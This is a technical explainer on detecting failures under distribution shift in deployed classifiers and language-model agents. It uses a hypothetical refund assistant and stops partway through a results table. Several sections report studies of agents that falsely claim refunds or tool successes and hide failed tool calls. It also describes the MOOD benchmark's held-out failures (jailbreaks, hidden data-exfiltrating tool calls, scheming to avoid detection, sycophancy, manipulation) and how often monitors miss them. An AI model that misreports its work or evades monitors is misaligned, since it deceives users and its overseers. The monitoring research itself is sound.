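# Detecting and Repairing Failures Under Distribution Shift in Deployed Learning Systems

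## What distribution shift is and why deployed systems fail silently

Distribution shift, which statisticians also call dataset shift, is a difference between a learning system's training data and the data it receives in use. Engineers fit such a system to a finite set of examples and test it on further examples from the same source, so a good test score measures performance only on data from that source. Once the system is in use, its inputs can change, as when a hospital installs a new scanner or a shop starts to sell something that no training example mentions. Accuracy often falls on the new inputs, usually without a crash or an error message. The problem affects both classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes, and agents built on large language models, which hold conversations and act through software tools. The people who run a system have to notice the failure,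 find its cause and repair it without damaging what already works.

A hypothetical online shop uses a language-model agent as its refund assistant, which handles 50,000 conversations a day. The assistant reads the customer's messages and the order record, applies the shop's refund policy, and pays, refuses or hands the case to staff. It fails on 0.5% of conversations, or 250 a day, for example by refusing a refund that the shop owes or announcing one that it never paid. The shop then launches a new product line, which soon makes up 4% of conversations while total traffic stays the same. The assistant fails on 20% of the conversations about the new line.

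### The distributions P and Q

Write X for an input, here the messages and the order record, and Y for the correct answer, here the outcome that the policy requires. The training distribution P gives the probability of each pair of X and Y in the source of the training data. The deployment distribution Q gives the same for the system's use. If R(P) and R(Q) are the system's error rates on pairs from P and from Q, then, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it,

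R(Q) = R(P) + Δ,

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. Ordinary testing estimates R(P). It puts no limit on Δ, because a system can answer perfectly wherever P supplied examples and arbitrarily badly everywhere else. Only an assumption about how Q relates to P can limit the damage.

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y), and the common assumptions about distribution shift are named for the factor that changes.

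Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (covariates), P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the rule that links inputs to correct answers, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then do the same with cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease where the number of infected people changes but their features do not. A diagnostic system trained on summer patients will miss winter flu, because a cough that usually meant a cold in July more often means flu in January.

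Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, whether an article is local or world news depends on where the newspaper is. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a negative word that becomes slang for something good. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and someone has to tell the system about it, for instance with new labelled examples.

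| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | A case for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | how often each input occurs | the correct answer to each input | Many customers start to write in Spanish |
| Label | how often each outcome is correct | what customers with a given outcome write | After the holidays the shop owes refunds to a larger share of those who write |
| Concept | the correct answer to some inputs | how often each input occurs | The shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 |

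Covariate shift can do harm even though the rule has not changed, because the system may never have learned the rule in the new region or may have learned a shortcut instead. Suppose that in the training conversations a photograph accompanied 95% of the valid claims and only 5% of the invalid ones. A system that checks only for a photograph is right 95% of the time. If customers of a new line send photographs with all sorts of questions, and the cue matches the correct outcome in only 30% of cases, its accuracy drops to 30%. The original data could not have exposed the shortcut, because the cue was reliable throughout.

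Real shifts usually combine more than one kind. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that a flu season changes how many people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change the symptoms. The shop's new line may also involve more than one kind of shift. If the ordinary refund policy covers the line and the assistant misreads unfamiliar order records, this is covariate shift. If the line has its own return window and nothing in the messages or records indicates it, there is concept shift as well. The 20% failure rate is consistent with either explanation.

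Engineers call an input in-distribution when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from that data in some respect that training did not cover. An OOD detector is a function that scores how much an input differs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the OOD label does not by itself identify which mechanism changed.

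### What counts as training data for a language model

For a classifier, P is usually easy to identify because it is the source of one labelled dataset, but a language model learns from several bodies of data in succession. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents these stages for a family of open models. In pre-training, the largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. In a middle stage, it trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including long documents and records of agents at work. For post-training, the team used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, to make separate experts in domains such as search and tool use. It then merged the experts and finally trained the merged model on demonstrations.

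The prompt, which is the text a model receives at run time, serves some of the same purposes as training data without changing any weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares the examples in a prompt to a tiny dataset from the target distribution, which can convey a local rule or format but can mislead the model if the examples are unrepresentative.

So P for the refund assistant is a mixture of many sources, and the shop will rarely know the proportions. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 open-weight model releases. Only three disclosed the mix of subject domains in enough detail to meet the audit's standard, and only two disclosed the mix of languages in enough detail. Researchers have the same problem. To get inputs that were certain to be out-of-distribution, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) planned to train a small model from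 scratch on machine-written stories free of typing errors, and then put typing errors into its inputs.

Dates are easier, because a model cannot have learned about events after its training data end. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts that point at January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a product that first went on sale in the autumn of 2026 is new to both. For everything else, operators can use a stand-in for P, such as a reference period in which the system worked acceptably and somebody checked its answers. The shop could use the weeks before the launch.

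### Harmful and benign shift

Almost any live system is under some shift almost all the time, and much of it does not matter. *Failing Loudly* (2018) already advised practitioners to separate malignant shifts from benign ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas made the distinction exact. A shift is harmful if

R(Q) > R(P) + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator fixes in advance, and benign otherwise. One of their examples shows how a large shift can be benign. Two classes of points form round clouds whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A dividing line halfway between the centres mislabels about 2.3% of each cloud, so its error rate is 2.3% whatever the mixture.

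Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how 14 shifts in real data affected pre-trained models that classify the rows of a table. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. They counted a shift as benign if accuracy fell by less than 4.8 points, a threshold derived from their sample size rather than from what users would tolerate. Seven of the 14 shifts were benign by this measure. On five of those seven, a standard statistical test that compares inputs without using the correct answers raised an alarm in nearly every trial. Such an alarm shows only that the data have changed, which probably happens often.

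For the refund assistant the calculation is short. The older products account for 48,000 conversations a day, of which 0.5%, or 240, fail. The new line accounts for 2,000, of which 20%, or 400, fail. That makes 640 failures a day, and as a rate

0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 20% = 0.48% + 0.80% = 1.28%.

Whether this shift counts as harmful depends on the shop's tolerance. The failure rate has risen by 0.78 percentage points, so a tolerance of one point over all traffic would class the shift as benign, even though the rate has more than doubled, to over two and a half times its previous level, and one in five conversations about the new line goes wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a relative version of the test, R(Q) > (1 + ε) R(P). With ε at 50%, the limit would be 0.75%, and the shift would clearly count as harmful. The relative version is safer when failures are rare before the shift, and a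 separate tolerance for each product line is safer still.

### Why the failures are silent

A classifier scores each of its classes and returns the one with the highest score, even when the input belongs to none of them. A language model likewise produces text whatever the input. Unless a system can abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case on, it returns the same kind of output when it fails as when it works.

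The tools a system calls can also hide failures. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent 219 deliberately altered queries to live commercial services from 27 vendors. The services could return an HTTP success code both when a query matched nothing and when the server did not understand it. Language-model agents noticed 12% of these failures and repaired none. In 41% of cases, they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find.

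Customer-service agents also report work that they have not done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from a benchmark with simulated customers and a database that records what the agent changed. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent claimed a success that the database contradicted. One agent announced a $686 refund that did not exist. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things, the share was 3%. Advani did not select these failures for distribution shift, so the percentages show how often failures take this form, not how often shift causes them.

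*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days in one personal-assistant system, which had 4,286 automated tests. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the incidents. In one, an error page got into the stored text that the model was to summarise, and the model turned it into a confident report on a crisis at the software company Hugging Face. Wu calls such behaviour "fail-plausible". The collection includes only failures that had a silent phase, all from a system that Wu runs, so it cannot show what share of all failures are silent.

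Correct answers would expose all this, but they come late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) list typical delays in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and a loan defaults months after the decision to lend. The refund assistant's labels are also more likely to reveal wrong refusals than wrong payments. A customer whom it wrongly refuses may complain within the hour or may shop elsewhere, while a customer whom it wrongly pays has no reason to write. Staff could label conversations themselves, but in a random hundred they would find 1.28 failures on average, against 0.5 before the launch, and few people would notice the difference.

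### Changes in the world and changes by the operator

The error rate can rise because the operator installed a new model version, edited the prompt or altered the pipeline that feeds data to the system, even if the customers have not changed. In the notation above, a new model or prompt replaces the system but leaves Q unchanged. Although the shop chose to launch the product line, the launch counts as a change in the world because it alters what customers ask, not how the assistant works. From the outside, changes to the assistant or its data pipeline look like changes in the world. In an example from Leest and colleagues, a data fault, in which a link between two tables fails, produces the same drop in recorded activity as users losing interest.

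In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. On April 16 it added a length limit to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the length limit had passed weeks of internal testing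 before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, infrastructure bugs degraded answers in August and September 2025, and the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

Rerunning stored conversations helps show whether the system or its environment has changed. If the new version does markedly worse than the old one on the same inputs, the system has changed. If it does as well as before while live failures rise, the customers or the policy have probably changed. This check only catches failures that the stored conversations trigger. It would have missed the bug of March 26, for example, if none of them included an hour's pause.

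### The prompt, rule and weight layers

An operator can repair a language-model system at three layers. The prompt layer is the instructions, examples and retrieved text that the model receives at run time; the shop could add a paragraph on the new line's return window. The rule layer is the code, filters and permissions outside the model that check, block or reroute its inputs and actions, such as a check that no refund exceeds the price on the order. The weight layer is the model's learned parameters, which engineers change by further training or direct editing. The survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, covers methods for the prompt layer (in-context learning and retrieval) and the weight layer (fine-tuning and model editing). *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a rule-layer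 method in which the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, withholds a value when a check proves that the service did not answer the request. Not every system offers all three layers. An ordinary image classifier has no prompt, and a shop that rents its model from another company may have no access to the weights.

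## Recognising a single input unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags an input x if its score S(x) exceeds a threshold. The detector doesn't need to know the correct answer, so it can run during a conversation. Papers differ on the sign of the score, but here a higher S(x) means a less familiar input.

### Fitting the detector and setting the threshold

The shop starts with inputs it regards as familiar, such as the refund assistant's conversations from before the launch that staff found acceptable, and splits them into two sets. It fits the detector on the first set by computing what the score will compare new inputs with, such as an average. It then scores the second set, the calibration set, and chooses a threshold t that only a small share α of those scores exceeds. This α is the false positive rate, the share of acceptable cases that the detector flags.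 With 10,000 calibration conversations and α = 1%, the shop sorts the scores in ascending order and sets t to the 9,900th, leaving 100 above it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies the same sorting rule to a nearest-neighbour detector. In live use, a program computes S(x) for each new conversation and flags it if S(x) > t. The shop can then hold the assistant's reply, pass the case to staff or log it.

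The calibration set should be separate from the inputs used to fit the detector, because those inputs tend to look more familiar to it than new ones do. If the shop reused them, the threshold could be too low, and the detector would flag more than 1% of acceptable conversations. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that relies on separate data. If calibration inputs and future familiar inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the detector flags a familiar input with probability at most α + 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of calibration inputs. With M = 999 and α = 1%, the limit is 1.1%. The guarantee covers only false alarms. The number of failures the detector catches depends on how far they lie from the familiar inputs, and no threshold rule can fix that number in advance.

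### Five scores

Two of the scores use a classifier's output. A classifier computes a number fᵢ(x), the logit, for each class i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ(x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability, because classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs:

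S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x).

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the paper's score as a general-purpose baseline that was still not easy to beat.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits and discard their overall size. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, keeps it:

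S(x) = −log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x).

If a two-class classifier gives one input the logits 12 and 4 and another 8 and 0, the top probability is 0.9997 for both, but the energies are about −12 and −8. The second input's higher energy marks it as less familiar. In a real example from the paper, a classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar picture and 0.99 to an unfamiliar one, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar pictures, the softmax score missed an average of 51% of unfamiliar ones across six datasets, while the energy score missed 33%.

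Other scores use hidden activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Write z(x) for the vector of activations at one layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training activations of each class c, with a separate mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

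S(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c).

The squared Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance to measure each deviation against the usual spread. If two activations vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the point (5, 0) scores 25 and the point (0, 5) scores only 0.25. In one test, at a 5% false positive rate, the basic version of this method caught 55% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 32% for maximum softmax probability. It caught 96% when Lee and colleagues also adjusted the input slightly and combined several layers. A model that only generates text has no classes, so the usual version for language models fits a single Gaussian.

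*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) dropped the assumption that activations follow a Gaussian. It scales every activation vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector, z₍ₖ₎:

S(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Perplexity uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text. For a text of L tokens x₁, …, x_L,

S(x) = exp(−(1/L) Σₗ log p(xₗ | x₁, …, xₗ₋₁)).

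A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Ren and colleagues (2023) used the logarithm of perplexity as a baseline for generated summaries and translations and found it limited, according to *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026).

A company that uses another provider's model may not have access to its logits or activations. It can still run a small open model on the same conversations and compute the scores from that model instead.

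### What these scores measure

None of the five formulas measures whether x came from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic flaw in detectors built on classifiers, which more data or a better formula will not remove. A classifier is trained to separate its own classes, so it need not learn what separates them from everything else. The researchers trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

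Scores built on probabilities have a different weakness. They measure doubt about which known class is right, and a blurred but ordinary photograph can cause plenty of it. (Doubt about an answer is useful in its own right for finding wrong answers, but it is not a measure of unfamiliarity.)

Li, Lu and colleagues also tested whether the activations held useful information that the Mahalanobis score did not use. When they kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator would need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing them. This seems a strong argument against expecting a universal detector, but a weaker one against a detector for one service, where a moderate gain over random checks may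 be worth having.

### The MOOD benchmark

Language models are trained on such broad text that, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs has become blurry. This makes it hard to test a detector on unfamiliar failures, because it is hard to tell which failures are unfamiliar. Guard models, separate models trained to classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, have the same problem because their developers train them on very large collections of known failures.

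In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training their own monitors on a restricted set of data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), allows a monitor to use only a pre-trained model and two datasets: 533,620 general examples of following instructions and 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It then tests the monitor on seven types of failure that are excluded from the restricted set.

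- Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request, for instance by writing it in code.
- In the first kind of function-calling deception, the assistant uses a tool that does not exist, or reports success after a tool has returned an error.
- In the second kind, the assistant makes tool calls that it hides from the user, such as emailing the user's data to a third party.
- Insecure code is an answer to a programming request that contains a security hole.
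- In the scheming conversations, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy is lavish flattery that puts the user's beliefs ahead of the truth.
- In the controlling conversations, the assistant subtly steers users towards actions that harm them.

Some of these failures appear in the pre-training text, so they are not new to the underlying model. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training, so leaving the failures out of that stage simulates meeting an unforeseen one. They also had a language model check samples of the training data for each failure. It usually reported matches in about 1% of cases or fewer, but the figure was 7.8% for controlling behaviour in the guard model's data. They attribute most of the matches to errors by the checking model.

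They combined a guard model with an OOD detector by adding their scores, S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x), and chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Recall is the share of real failures that a monitor flags. They set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the combined monitors could not do better simply by flagging more of those. The results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, were as follows.

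| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Function calls: missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Function calls: hidden use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
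| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% for the full combination include the familiar failures in the first row. Over the seven held-out types alone, recall was 31.3% for the guard model and 39.2% for the full combination, so even the best of these monitors missed about three in five of the failures that its training data did not cover.

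The gain also varied with the underlying model. Adding two detectors raised a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor's average to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model from the same family. With Gemma 2 27B, the same two detectors added only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model. Using five guard models instead of one also helped little, because the five made highly correlated judgements.

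### Why some failures stayed nearly invisible

In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. In the guard model's training data, function calls succeeded and were labelled "safe", so the model had learned that such conversations are safe. The model has a similar problem with insecure code, where the harm lies in a detail of the program and looks nothing like the harmful replies in the training set.

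Perplexity does not help much here because it averages over the whole text. Suppose an ordinary token in a 1,000-token conversation has a negative log probability of 2 and an odd one has 10. With no odd tokens, the perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. Ten odd tokens raise the average to 2.08 and the perplexity to only 8.0, which could easily be lost in the normal variation between conversations. If 300 tokens are odd, as may happen in a flattering reply, the perplexity rises to 81. When Feng and colleagues plotted the perplexity of single tokens, many tokens stood out in the flattering replies, but very few did in the false report of a successful tool call.

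The Mahalanobis detector did better on these types, but the detection rate it improved on was near zero. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of another guard model, the familiar conversations fell mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, with function calls and code well away from it. The detector still caught fewer than 9% of them at the 1% threshold. The weighted sum is probably part of the reason, because the total falls when the guard model is confident that a conversation is safe, and the OOD score then has to be higher to compensate.

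More varied training data helped with only some types. After Feng and colleagues trained the 9B guard model on the six other types as well, its recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but its recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%. The refund assistant's false refund announcements closely resemble the playlist case, so this kind of detector probably won't catch them. Checking the announcements against the shop's payment records would be more reliable.

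### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance 98.4%. The language was new to the detector, but flagging it would have meant treating harmless conversations from Swahili-speaking customers as suspicious.

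Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data on which they fitted the Mahalanobis detector. This reduced its false-alarm rate to 7.6%, still several times the intended rate, while its average recall on failures stayed at 44.8%. An operator can apparently correct a false alarm of this kind in an afternoon without retraining the assistant, though someone has to confirm that the added conversations are harmless.

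The opposite error is harder to fix. Under concept shift, such as when the shop shortens its return window, the assistant may keep applying the old rule. A detector that checks only the customers' messages cannot catch this error, because the messages look the same as before.

### Newer detectors for language-model services

SCOPE is a gate that rejects requests outside a service's remit, such as a medical question to a shop's assistant, before the model writes a reply. It uses the layer of an unmodified language model where a simple linear classifier best separates requests inside the remit from examples outside it. The threshold is set on calibration requests as described above. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, with each detector set to catch 95% of outside requests on a banking task, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly rejected 96% of valid requests, energy 56% and maximum softmax probability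 50%, while SCOPE rejected none. SCOPE had the advantage of training on examples of outside requests, which the other three do not use.

That advantage can disappear when the examples are unrepresentative. In a later experiment, the service supported 38 kinds of banking request and had to reject 39 closely related kinds. SCOPE's linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.70 for Mahalanobis distance at the same layer. A method with a good AUROC can still miss unfamiliar inputs at its calibrated threshold. On a set of unfamiliar texts from a different task, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 but flagged none of them. The researchers also paraphrased 500 supported banking requests, all of which the service should have answered. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, and the linear classifier flagged 13%.

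Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. Three public embedding models turn each prompt into vectors. For each model, the method computes four measures of how the prompt relates to its nearest neighbours in the safe set, and a density model then scores the resulting twelve numbers. When set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in the OffensEval benchmark, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, against 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard and 51.7% for Google's Perspective API. It did less well on subtler material. At the same detection rate, it wrongly flagged about 16% of safe prompts on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but over 80% on XSTest. Checking every 20 tokens during generation slowed a server by 1.5% on a load of 500 prompts and by 6% on 5,000.

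These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. The safe test prompts were held out from the same collection as the fitting data, while the harmful ones came from separate benchmarks, so a detector that recognised only a prompt's source or language would also score well. Ganguly and colleagues report stable performance across more than 14 languages, but that does not show how many harmless German or Japanese prompts the detector would flag. MOOD's Swahili test measures this kind of false alarm, and MOOD's Mahalanobis detector failed it at first.

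Detectors for text often average the activations of all tokens before measuring a distance, but very different texts can have the same average. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), so every text averages to roughly (0, 0). AP-OOD addresses this problem by replacing the plain mean with weighted averages and learning which tokens to weight most. If all weights are equal, it reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

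Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summariser trained on BBC articles, with a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar texts. It missed 4.67% of unfamiliar texts on average, against 27.84% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On English-to-French translation, the share of misses fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%. The models were small by current standards, and they leave large language models to future work. It is an open question whether AP-OOD would catch a single false sentence about a tool call, though its design suits that problem better than a plain average does.

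### What a detector would find at the shop

Suppose the shop's detector flags 60% of conversations about the new line and 1% of all others, in both cases independently of whether the assistant fails. The daily numbers follow from the traffic and failure rates given earlier.

| | Conversations | Failures | Flagged | Failures among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New line | 2,000 | 400 | 1,200 | 240 |
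| Older products | 48,000 | 240 | 480 | 2.4 |
| Total | 50,000 | 640 | 1,680 | 242.4 |

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, is 242.4 / 1,680, or about 14%, so about six out of seven flags are false alarms. Recall, the share of real failures that are flagged, is 242.4 / 640, or about 38%, so the detector misses most failures. At three minutes per conversation, staff would need 84 hours to read one day's flags.

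They can read just a sample of the flagged conversations. A random hundred would contain about 14 failures, compared with 1.28 in a random hundred from all traffic. Before the launch, the same detector would have flagged about 500 conversations a day, so the rise to 1,680 is also a sign of change, even if nobody reads any of them. Tests on whole batches of inputs make this idea precise.

Within the new line, the detector does no better than chance, because flagged and unflagged conversations both fail 20% of the time. It is useful only for drawing staff's attention to the line. Once they notice the pattern, they can review new-line conversations directly. One day's 2,000 conversations would contain 400 failures, for a precision of 20% and a recall of 62.5%.

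Applying the remedy from the Swahili test now could do harm. If the shop added new-line conversations to the detector's reference data before repairing the assistant, and the flag rate on the new line fell to 1%, the detector would flag 500 conversations a day, of which only about six would be failures. The 400 daily failures on the new line would continue. Repairing the assistant first, and then adding new-line conversations that staff have checked, would be safer.

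## Recognising a single answer likely to be wrong

A model can answer a familiar input wrongly. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a pair of shoes, and the assistant misreads the delivery date. An OOD detector is unlikely to flag the request because nothing about it is unusual. Of the shop's 640 daily failures, 240 concern the older products, and the detector in the last example caught about two of those. To find the rest, the shop needs a score that estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong.

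### Calibration

Many systems attach a confidence c to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is right. The system is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(the answer is right | c = p) = p.

Of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 should then be right. To measure calibration, engineers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

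ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Calibration holds only for a particular distribution. The system that checks only for a photograph was right 95% of the time in training, so its confidence of 0.95 was calibrated there. On the product line where its accuracy drops to 30%, it still reports 0.95 because it doesn't distinguish these photographs from those in training.

A score can be well calibrated without helping to identify failures. Before the launch, 0.5% of conversations failed, so a confidence of 0.995 for every conversation would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to check. The AUROC matters more for that purpose, and here it measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, rather than unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

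### Token probability and repeated samples

The easiest signal to compute is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product falls as answers get longer, so a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give 0.37, about the same as ten tokens at 0.9. Engineers therefore often use perplexity, which corrects for length, but one wrong date in a long reply barely changes it. Token probability also reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts, since the probability of a single meaning is split among "yes", "certainly" and "of course".

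Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model checks. If p(C) is the total probability of the answers in group C, or simply the share of samples in it, then

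SE = −Σ_C p(C) log p(C).

Suppose a customer wants to return a jacket bought 20 days ago, and the shop samples ten replies. Six approve the refund in various words, three refuse it and one offers store credit. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. If all ten approve the refund, each in different words, the semantic entropy is 0, but the entropy over exact wordings is ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

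Now suppose the shop has cut its return window from 30 days to 14, but the assistant's prompt still contains the old rule. All ten replies wrongly approve the refund, so the entropy is 0. Sampling reveals errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently, which are the kind concept shift tends to produce.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Ten replies to each of 50,000 conversations make 500,000 replies a day, and grouping ten replies takes up to 90 comparisons, one for each ordered pair. If the system is an agent, the shop must also make sure the extra runs don't pay any refunds.

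### Distance to the next-best token

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, looked for a signal of hallucination that needs neither repeated samples nor training. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination. They treat a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. At each step, the last layer turns the activation vector z into a logit w_v·z + b_v for every token v, so methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to classifiers can apply.

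One of their two scores, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token overtook the top one. If ĉ is the top token and c a rival, the distance to the boundary between them is

D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

If two tokens have weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) and no biases, their logits at z = (3, 1) are 9 and 4, and the distance is (9 − 4)/5 = 1. At z = (2, 1), the logits are 6 and 4, and the distance falls to (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The method averages this distance over the k strongest rivals, divides by the distance of z from the mean training activation, and then averages over all tokens in the answer. A low result means high uncertainty. The other score, NCI, subtracts the mean training activation from z and measures how closely the result points in the direction of the top token's weight vector.

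The mean activation over a large language model's whole training set is hard to compute, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where all tokens' logits are as close to equal as possible. For a model without biases in its last layer, that point is the origin.

The scores were compared on commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra problems (AQuA). SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions among samples, and P(True) uses a second prompt to ask the model whether its answer is true. Each method that relies on repeated sampling used three samples.

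| AUROC | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
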